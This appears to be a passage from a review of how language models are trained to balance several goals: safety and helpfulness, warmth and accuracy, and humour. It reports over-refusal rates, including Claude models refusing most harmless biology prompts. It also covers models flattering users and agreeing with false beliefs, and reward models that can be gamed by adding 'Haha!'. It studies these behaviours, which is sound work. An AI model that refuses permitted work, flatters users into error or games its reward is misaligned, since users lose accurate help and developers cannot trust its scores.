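Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives zero reward to both a detailed dangerous answer (1 for helpfulness, 0 for safety) and a useless refusal (0 and 1). Adding the scores would give each a reward of 1. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so the model can earn a good reward on a request that it shouldn't fulfil. Such a response is close to the "hostage negotiator" behaviour described in 2022.

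Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with the new safety training was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety information 2, so a model that replaces refusals with advice gains a point almost automatically.

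The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The remaining mistakes may also be milder. Yuan and colleagues graded 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies about dangerous biology as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, although those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

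*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives along with, or instead of, a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure on difficult requests. The card reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones.

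### How often models still refuse needlessly

How often models refuse requests depends heavily on the subject. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on public collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of medical questions in nine languages, and *RefusalBench* (2026) tested prompts from biological research.

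| Harmless requests | Models | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, an older collection | six models | 0.4–2.8% |
| FalseReject, a newer one | six models | 15.2–45.2% |
| Medical questions | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| Medical questions | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Biological research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Biological research | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |

The problem of outright refusals is nearly solved for everyday medical questions, though *HealMed* didn't count vague or overcautious answers. Refusals are still a problem in biology. The two Claude figures are rough because they rest on only 12 harmless prompts with five attempts each, but a refusal rate of 92% is high enough to be clear even in a small sample.

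Training isn't responsible for all of this. Companies also run separate filters that intercept requests or replies. On another collection of harmless prompts, OR-Bench-Hard, Jordan found that the filter on Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% while the model itself refused 6.2%. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed flagged requests to a weaker model. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that over 95% of sessions never triggered this. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* relays a report from the testing company Vals AI that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Both figures can be true, since few people ask a chatbot about either subject.

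A low rate of needless refusal can also come with worse handling of harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

total reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × humour

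The weights determine how the model trades helpfulness against humour. With w at 0.75, the model should give up a point of helpfulness only if it gains at least three points of humour. The effect of the weights also depends on the range of each score. If helpfulness scores spread over six points and humour scores over one, equal weights will mostly produce a helpful model.

A weighted sum can overlook good compromises. Suppose a model can give three replies to a question:

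| Reply | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A reply is on the Pareto front if no other available reply is at least as good on every trait and better on one. All three replies are on it, because switching from any one of them to another gains on one trait and loses on the other. Many users would probably pick C, which is fairly useful and fairly funny. But no choice of weights puts C first, because A's total is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is always 0.45, while either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5.

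The KL penalty softens this a little. If the three replies start out equally likely and the weights are equal, the optimal policy produces C about 23% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 0.3% of the time at β = 0.01. At the lower value, users see the dry answer or the useless joke nearly every time.

Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does, would select C, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2 and both A and B get zero. Multiplication suits traits that are worthless without each other. That is a reasonable way to treat helpfulness and safety, but it fits helpfulness and humour less well, because an answer about boiling an egg can be good without being funny.

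### A limit on one trait

A developer can also maximise one trait while holding another to a limit. Yuan and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that treats harm as a cost with a ceiling. Training enforces the ceiling with a multiplier, λ:

average helpfulness − λ × (average harm − limit)

While the model is over the harm limit, λ rises and training penalises harm more heavily. Once the model is comfortably under the limit, λ falls. The developer therefore chooses the limit, and training adjusts the weight to meet it. A limit is easier to explain to other people than a weight of 0.3, and it suits harm better than humour because few developers have a minimum level of humour in mind.

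The best choice depends on whether the limit applies to each reply or to the average. Suppose the developer wants as much help as possible with a humour score of at least 0.4. If every reply has to meet the limit, C is the best choice. If only the average has to, the model does better by giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which averages 0.4 for humour and 0.6 for help, but every user then gets a reply that fails on one trait. Averaging also changes the front. A model that gives A and B equally often averages 0.5 on both traits, which beats C, so C is not on a front drawn from averages. Published fronts for language models usually plot averages over many prompts, which can't show whether a model blends two traits in each reply or alternates between them.

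### Weights that the user sets

A limit or a weight fixed during training applies to everyone. Several methods instead let the user choose the weights at run time, which suits a trait like humour because people want different amounts of it. Rewarded Soups trains one model per trait and averages their parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. MOD also trains one model per trait but combines their predictions for each token. GenARM leaves the main model unchanged and trains a reward model for each trait to score possible next tokens. It multiplies those scores by the user's weights and adds them to the main model's own scores. PARM works similarly but uses a single reward model that takes the weights as an input.

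Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object that such methods add up the traits without considering how they interact. Their alternative, CAGE, borrows from economics the idea of several clients who each pay the same agent to act in their interest. Here each trait is a client and the language model is the agent. For each new token, CAGE works as follows:

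1. It takes the 50 likeliest next tokens and gets each trait's score for them from the GenARM reward models.
2. Each trait offers an incentive for each token, between zero and the trait's score times the user's weight.
3. The model adjusts its probabilities by the formula for the RLHF optimum, with the total incentive as the reward and τ in place of β.
4. A trait's payoff is the average weighted score it gets from those probabilities minus the average incentive it pays, so overpaying is wasteful. A solver adjusts the traits' offers in turn until none of them changes.

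The paper proves that this procedure has only one possible outcome, which maximises the weighted sum of the scores minus two penalties, a KL penalty and a penalty on the token whose probability has fallen furthest. This somewhat weakens the objection to adding traits up, because CAGE still maximises a weighted sum, with stronger protection against dropping options altogether. If it had to choose between replies A, B and C from equal starting probabilities, C still couldn't end up the most probable.

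### How well the common-agency method does

In their main test, Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,000 prompts, using Alpaca-7B, a small and very old model. They ran each method with a range of weights on the two traits and summarised the results in two numbers. Hypervolume is the area of the region that a method's results beat, measured from a fixed reference point, so it grows when the results improve or cover a wider range of trade-offs. To get the mean inner product, they multiplied each trait's score by the weight the user gave it, added these up, and averaged the totals over all the settings.

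| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114 | 0.513 | not reported |
| GenARM | 111 | 0.506 | 22 |
| PARM | 103 | 0.502 | 14 |
| CAGE | 261 | 0.795 | 67 |

CAGE's hypervolume is 2.3 times the best baseline's, an improvement of 129%, though the paper reports more than 200%. A user would wait three times as long as with GenARM. The same two reward models helped set up the training signal and scored the final replies, so part of the gain could come from fitting those particular models.

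The second test added humour and compared CAGE only with GenARM. It used 200 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dialogues, Llama 2 7B Chat as the main model, and 31 combinations of weights. Overall, the two methods had nearly equal hypervolume, 7.26 for CAGE and 7.17 for GenARM. CAGE won clearly when the weights covered only helpfulness and humour, scoring 2.26 to GenARM's 1.60, but GenARM won when they covered only harmlessness and humour.

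In one example of how the weights change a reply, a user discussing whether music classes for babies are worthwhile remarks that repeating songs is good up to a point. With all the weight on helpfulness, both methods give earnest advice about exposing babies to music, and GenARM's reply scores slightly higher, at 3.08 against 2.84. With all the weight on humour, GenARM adds emojis and writes "Haha!" and "it's not like I'm a music expert or anything!", while CAGE writes "90s, 80s, whatever. 20s? You got lucky there!" Both replies score almost exactly 1.0 for humour, but CAGE's scores higher on harmlessness, at −1.24 against −2.17.

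The example shows that the weights work, since the same model's output changes from leaflet-style text to banter without retraining. It is weaker evidence about the game between the traits, because with all the weight on one trait, the others have no influence and there is no negotiation.

### What the humour score measures

Neither of those replies is very funny. They are informal, and CAGE's barely makes sense. The score came from a public classifier called "humor-no-humor", whose name suggests it sorts text as humorous or not. Chen, Zhu and colleagues highlighted emojis, banter and casual wording as the signs of humour in the replies, and they report no human ratings.

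Like any proxy, the classifier may reward surface features of a joke, such as a "haha", even when there is no joke. It also seems to have given both replies close to its maximum score, so its scores couldn't distinguish a good joke from a bad one even if a method produced a good one. A simple test would be to add only emojis to a plain answer and measure how much the score changes.

CAGE outperformed GenARM most clearly on the trade-off between helpfulness and humour, which shows that it is better at raising the humour score while keeping replies helpful. Whether it makes an assistant funnier is an open question, and answering it would require a definition of humour that includes whether the joke suits the conversation.

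### Traits, data or method?

A measured trade-off applies only to the replies that a particular model gives after a particular kind of training. If someone writes a reply D that scores 0.8 for both help and humour, C is no longer on the front, and its compromise appears to have been unnecessary. To test whether a conflict between traits is avoidable, a developer can keep the definitions of the traits fixed and change something else. If both traits improve, or one improves without the other getting worse, the earlier conflict was at least partly avoidable. When training for warmth makes a model less accurate, that conflict may be avoidable too.

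By that test, much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was avoidable. Larger reward models learned both traits from the same data with less loss of performance. OpenAI's two matched models had the same design and amount of safety training, but the one trained with the new reward was more helpful and no less safe, so the refusing model can't have been on the Pareto front. Bai and colleagues also found that adding comparisons of summaries to the training data harmed neither trait, so objectives don't always compete.

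Helpfulness and humour probably conflict even less in principle. A joke takes some words and some of the reader's patience, but an answer about how long to cook eggs can be both witty and correct. When a model has to choose between them, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of replies that do both, or a humour score that rewards chatter.

Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is inherent in the traits themselves. If a user wants working instructions for a weapon, the same details make the reply both useful and dangerous, and better data won't change that. The developer can only decide where to draw the line. OpenAI moved its line when it introduced safe completions. Under the old policy, the model was to refuse anything that resembled advice on wrongdoing, while the new policy allows, for example, a broad overview of common car theft methods. Some of the extra helpfulness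 may therefore come from a narrower definition of harm, although the reviewers who applied their own standards didn't find the new model less safe.

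## Warmth and flattery: an Oxford experiment and a ChatGPT update

People often soften the truth to spare each other's feelings, and language models learn from human text. Training a model to sound kinder might therefore also make it less likely to tell users they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users. The two cases involved different kinds of training and support different conclusions, though researchers tend to cite them together.

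### How the Oxford team trained warm models

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions, by seeming trustworthy, friendly and sociable. The definition comes from social psychology, where warmth is a judgement about whether someone means to help or harm. Their definition covers only the impression a reply makes, so a friendly reply with dangerous advice still counts as warm.

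The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users. The team selected 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, balanced across factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and everything else. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, more words like "we", a more informal tone and more validation of the user, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. The team then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o.

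All of the training was SFT, with no ratings of replies, reward model or reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model imitates warm replies, not whether raters prefer warmth to accuracy. The team compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some corrections in the others, the models learned to do the same, and part of the effect came from the content of the data.

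The researchers tracked warmth during training with a measure called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to calculate how much more probable a text is after an opening like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the team tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

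The four tests had checkable answers and covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers also asked each question with added sentences where the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship to the model or said how much was at stake. They repeated every version with a false belief added, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Agreeing with such a belief is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

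The team's plain-language summary, Synthetic Society Lab's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models explain that this is a hoax, but a warm model might answer that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

### How much accuracy the models lost

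The warm models made more errors on all four tests. On the plain questions, their error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The overall increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for the model and the test.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.43 |
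| An expression of emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was 60% wider when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher when users stated a false belief, but it was already about 7 points higher when they stated no belief, so only about 4 points reflect extra sycophancy.

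The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the averages for plain questions reaches 10, and the highest average for any condition is 12.1. Some individual results were clearly worse than average (the scale on one chart of Qwen 32B's results extends to a loss of 25 points), so the abstract's range probably describes particular models under particular conditions. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at it.

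Some of the publicity replaced percentage points with percentages. The University of Oxford (2026) correctly repeated the abstract's range in percentage points, but the institute's announcement, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), said that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The *Telegraph* used almost the same words, according to the Synthetic Society Lab's list of press coverage. In Colombia, *Los chatbots de inteligencia artificial "amables" cometen hasta 30% más errores* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026) reported 10% to 30% more errors.

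These are different quantities. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model makes 50% more errors and its accuracy is 12.5% lower. The Colombian version understates the effect, because the average relative increase in errors was 60.3%. The student newspaper Cherwell's *Oxford study warns 'friendly' AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users* (2026) overstates it, reporting increases of 10 to 30 points for every model on every task. That can't be right, since no test had an average increase of even 9 points. Overall, the warm models gave about seven more wrong answers per hundred plain questions, and about twelve more when the user sounded sad.

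### What the controls rule out

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models on two standard benchmarks, one of broad knowledge and one of school mathematics. The scores stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training hadn't simply removed their safeguards.

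Length explains little of the effect. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length still left an increase of 6.99 points.

The most important control was "cold" training. The team had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style and trained three of the models on the rewritten versions. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher), had included only two cold models. Error rates for the cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently below the warm models'. This is good evidence that the style of the training data affects error rates.

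The comparison with cold training doesn't quite show that warmth made the models worse, because a direct and concise style may itself help a model answer factual questions. The comparison is also less reliable for GPT-4o. It became unstable during cold training, so the team had to train the cold version more gently than the warm one, and it may have had less opportunity to get worse.

Finally, the researchers prompted three unmodified models to be warm. Accuracy often fell here too, but by less and not as consistently. The largest losses were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, both when the user had stated a false belief.

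### Warmth or retraining?

The Oxford experiment lacked a control model trained on the original ShareGPT replies, with no rewriting. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the Oxford data at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

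| Test | After training on the original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 | −6 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 |

Retraining lowered scores on these tests, but the warm rewriting did not lower them further. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long chats, and the tests, which ask single factual questions.

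That is a serious objection to the Oxford result, at least for small models. It's weaker for large ones, since the cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o were trained on the same kind of conversations and lost little or no accuracy. The two experiments also differ in data size and test format. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as much data and gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, which leave a model no room to hedge or humour the user. Neither team trained a large model on the unrewritten replies, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

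Shi and colleagues also question how the Oxford team measured warmth. They compared automatic measures with people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. SocioT Warmth agreed with people only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 80% of the time. But empathy and warmth aren't identical, and the Oxford team had human ratings to support its claim that the models became warmer.

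### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the errors

If the mismatch is the problem, better data should help. Shi and colleagues built a second set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task they tested. GPT-4o wrote every reply warmly in one version and matched its tone to the task in the other: direct for mathematics, firm with users who pressed a mistaken view, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

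Most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even for the version that was always warm. The exception was MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. Honesty on MASK fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models trained to be always warm. With the matched tone, it fell by 8 points in one model and 6 in another, and rose by 20 in the third. Constant warmth therefore seems to make models less honest under pressure, and the paper's title seems too favorable to empathy. But the firm examples also taught the models to resist pressure, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

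The models with matched tones were also less empathetic than the always-warm ones. Shi and colleagues scored the original, always-warm and matched versions of each model on six measures of empathy, and the always-warm version ranked first in 17 of 18 comparisons. A developer who wants a companion that comforts people would lose some of that empathy by using a matched version.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary warmth training weakened refusals in some small models. They then rewrote the user's side of the training conversations to be more disagreeable and had the assistant respond warmly and calm things down. The resulting models stayed warm and resisted harmful requests better than the originals. Their main tests were of safety, so they provide little evidence about factual errors, but the idea seems promising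 because a model can't learn from its data how to disagree kindly if the users in the data never give it a reason to disagree.

There is very little evidence about reinforcement learning for warmth. Shi and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for empathy, along with response length and quality, in a single preliminary run. The model's empathy rose, but its factual recall and honesty under pressure fell.

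### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's problem did involve reinforcement learning. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also introduced newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

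A simple weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes half a point off a flattering reply and the user signal adds one point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery loses 0.2 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.1, and training starts to favour it even though neither signal has changed its verdict. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.)

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on automatic tests of ability and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease.

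By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fit that explanation well, since a user can enjoy a compliment when rating it and later regret the decision it encouraged.

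OpenAI then promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even when the user tests looked good. It said it would make sycophancy tests part of the release process and give some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

### What the experiment and the incident each show

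The Oxford study compares models that differ in one planned respect, so it can support the causal claim that training on warmly rewritten replies made those models less accurate. It involved no users or reward signal. The GPT-4o incident shows that a major company using reinforcement learning and user ratings can release a sycophantic model without noticing. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of versions trained with and without the new signal, so its explanation is an informed guess.

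OpenAI also didn't report that the updated model made more factual errors. The company had been trying to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective", which isn't the same as making it warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the reversal as a sign that the trade-off they found is already appearing in real products. The incident supports their broader point that personality changes need safety testing, but it's poor evidence that warmth itself causes errors.

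Both cases leave developers with the problem that many users like warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was cold and asked for the old one back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and made GPT-5 friendlier. In its first statement about the April update, OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities because it said one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. GPT-5 launched with preset personalities, which OpenAI renamed and expanded in November 2025. In December, it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

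Letting users choose the tone is a sensible response to differing tastes. But the Oxford results are most worrying for people such as sad users who want comfort, and they may be among those who choose the warmest setting.

### How RLHF amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight preference for agreement among raters can turn into a strong tendency in the model. Their argument starts from the formula for the RLHF optimum, in which training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β). (They write β for the inverse of its meaning here.)

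Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share that agree before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) among the agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average among the corrections. After training:

share that agree = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the model initially agrees 20% of the time with the claim that coughing stops heart attacks, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeing replies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and agreement rises from 20% to 65%. If the model initially agreed only 0.1% of the time, agreement would rise to just 0.7%. Sycophancy therefore grows most on questions where the starting model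 gives mixed answers.

Training doesn't always favor the kind of reply with the higher average reward. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing replies score 0 and the other one, perhaps especially charming flattery, scores 3. Agreeing replies then average only 0.03. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with β at 1 lowers agreement to about 30%. With β at 0.25, however, training makes the rare high-scoring flattery so much more common that agreement rises to about 97%. A developer who had tested the reward model on typical replies would still expect the training to reduce sycophancy.

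Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters' preferences. When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, agreeing replies get a higher average reward than corrections if the average log-odds that raters choose agreement over correction are positive. This average can differ from a majority vote. If raters slightly prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten (55% to 45%) but strongly prefer the correction in the tenth (95% to 5%), corrections get the higher average reward.

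Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect ratings from the same people who wrote the prompts.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took questions that included a false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the final answer more sycophantic on those questions, but less sycophantic on the other 60% to 70% or so. This optimisation therefore didn't create the bias, which was already present in the reward models' scores.

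The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the first coughing example, λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' preference, so agreement stays at 20%. The paper proves that this correction stops sycophancy from growing while changing the trained model as little as possible. The correction doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was there before training, and the researchers haven't trained a model with it. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained to score well could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

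### Where sycophancy comes from in practice

Human preference data contains less of this bias than the argument might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected replies in three datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's 2022 data, 8.6 in votes from Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

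Much of the preference appeared where agreeing with the user was correct. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points on Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and what they think the task is.

AI judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would lead a judge to favour sycophantic replies, and found 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the values were emphasised than when they were suppressed. That is a modest effect for values chosen because they favour sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

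Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on human feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly each model favored the correct answer over a wrong one, and how much of that preference disappeared when the prompt included a sentence like "I think the answer is B", where B was the wrong answer. The model switches to B only if the sentence removes the whole preference.

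Base models already yielded to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor's than to those of a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger, so the models changed their answers less often. A test that only counts changed answers would show this as progress against sycophancy, even though the claims influenced the models about as much as before, or more.

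When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base did. Naming a wrong alternative led to even more switching. The post-trained models then switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

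The models were already sycophantic after SFT. Later preference training reduced the sycophancy in the Tülu 3 models, but each further stage made it worse in OLMo 2. Preference training therefore can't be the only cause, which fits the Oxford finding that imitation is enough to make a model more sycophantic.

Recent measurements vary widely with the kind of pressure and the kind of claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models, repeatedly given the same false statement, affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model. The problem looks worse in personal matters. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of that difference may only be good manners, because affirming someone's action isn't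 always a mistake.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Personalisation had the largest effect they found on that measure. Placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

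## Humour: training a model to joke in ordinary conversation

To train a model for humour, developers need a definition of it that software can apply to many thousands of replies. They can check a sycophantic answer against the facts, but they have no such reference for whether a reply was funny.

### What counts as funny

The best-known theory of humour, incongruity–resolution, holds that a joke breaks an expectation and then makes sense in an unexpected way. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, illustrate it with a cartoon of a giant germ in an aeroplane seat, captioned "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The germ is absurd, but any cramped passenger might make the same complaint. Surprise is easy to compute, because a language model gives unexpected text a low probability. But gibberish also gets a low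 probability, and whether a surprise makes sense depends on what the reader knows.

A developer could instead judge jokes by the audience's reaction. Laughter is close to what a comedian wants, but most laughter from chatbot users goes unrecorded, and people also laugh out of politeness or because others are laughing. During training, a language model usually has to replace the audience, so the reward is only a prediction of laughter.

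Competitions tend to use votes, and count a joke as funnier if people pick it over another one. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), a contest in computer-written humour, worked this way. Voting doesn't require a theory of humour, but it can't show whether either joke was good, and voters often disagree. In *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), three people judged 60 pairs of computer-written jokes, and all three made the same choice in 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

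### Office banter and the surprise test

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried to turn both surprise and predicted laughter into rewards for ordinary conversation. Each session is a chat between two language models that share an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. On scheduled turns, the partner model is told to tease, joke, complain, swear in frustration or point out something odd. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is told to reply naturally in one or two sentences. It isn't told to be funny, which seems right for an assistant, since few people want a joke in every answer.

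The surprise test starts with two predictions of the reply, an ordinary one and one with a twist. Software converts the predictions and the actual reply into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The reply passes if it is far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with the twist.

Larson checked the test on real replies with their words shuffled. It passed 13 of 50 shuffled replies and 12 of 50 witty ones. Jokes depend heavily on word order, and the embeddings evidently held too little information about it. The test would have been a poor reward even without this flaw, because it rejected 38 of the 50 witty replies.

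Larson tried to fix this by also requiring fluent text, measured by how improbable each reply was under a chat model. This score perfectly separated the scrambled text from the real text, but the combined test still rejected some witty replies. It also failed two broader checks of whether it agreed with a separate judge and whether it gave a useful training signal among replies to the same prompt. Larson never used it for training. Some conflict between fluency and wit is probably unavoidable, because a good pun is also an improbable string of words.

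### The audience model and "Haha!"

Larson's reward comes from an audience model, GLM-4.5-Air, which continues the conversation as the other participant. The humour score depends on the probability that this model's next message begins with laughter.

To look for shortcuts, Larson added short endings to replies in 500 saved conversations. Adding "Haha!" raised the natural log of the probability of laughter by an average of 6.36, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 580. A laughing emoji multiplied it by about 310 and "Nice!" by about 3, while "Okay." made almost no difference.

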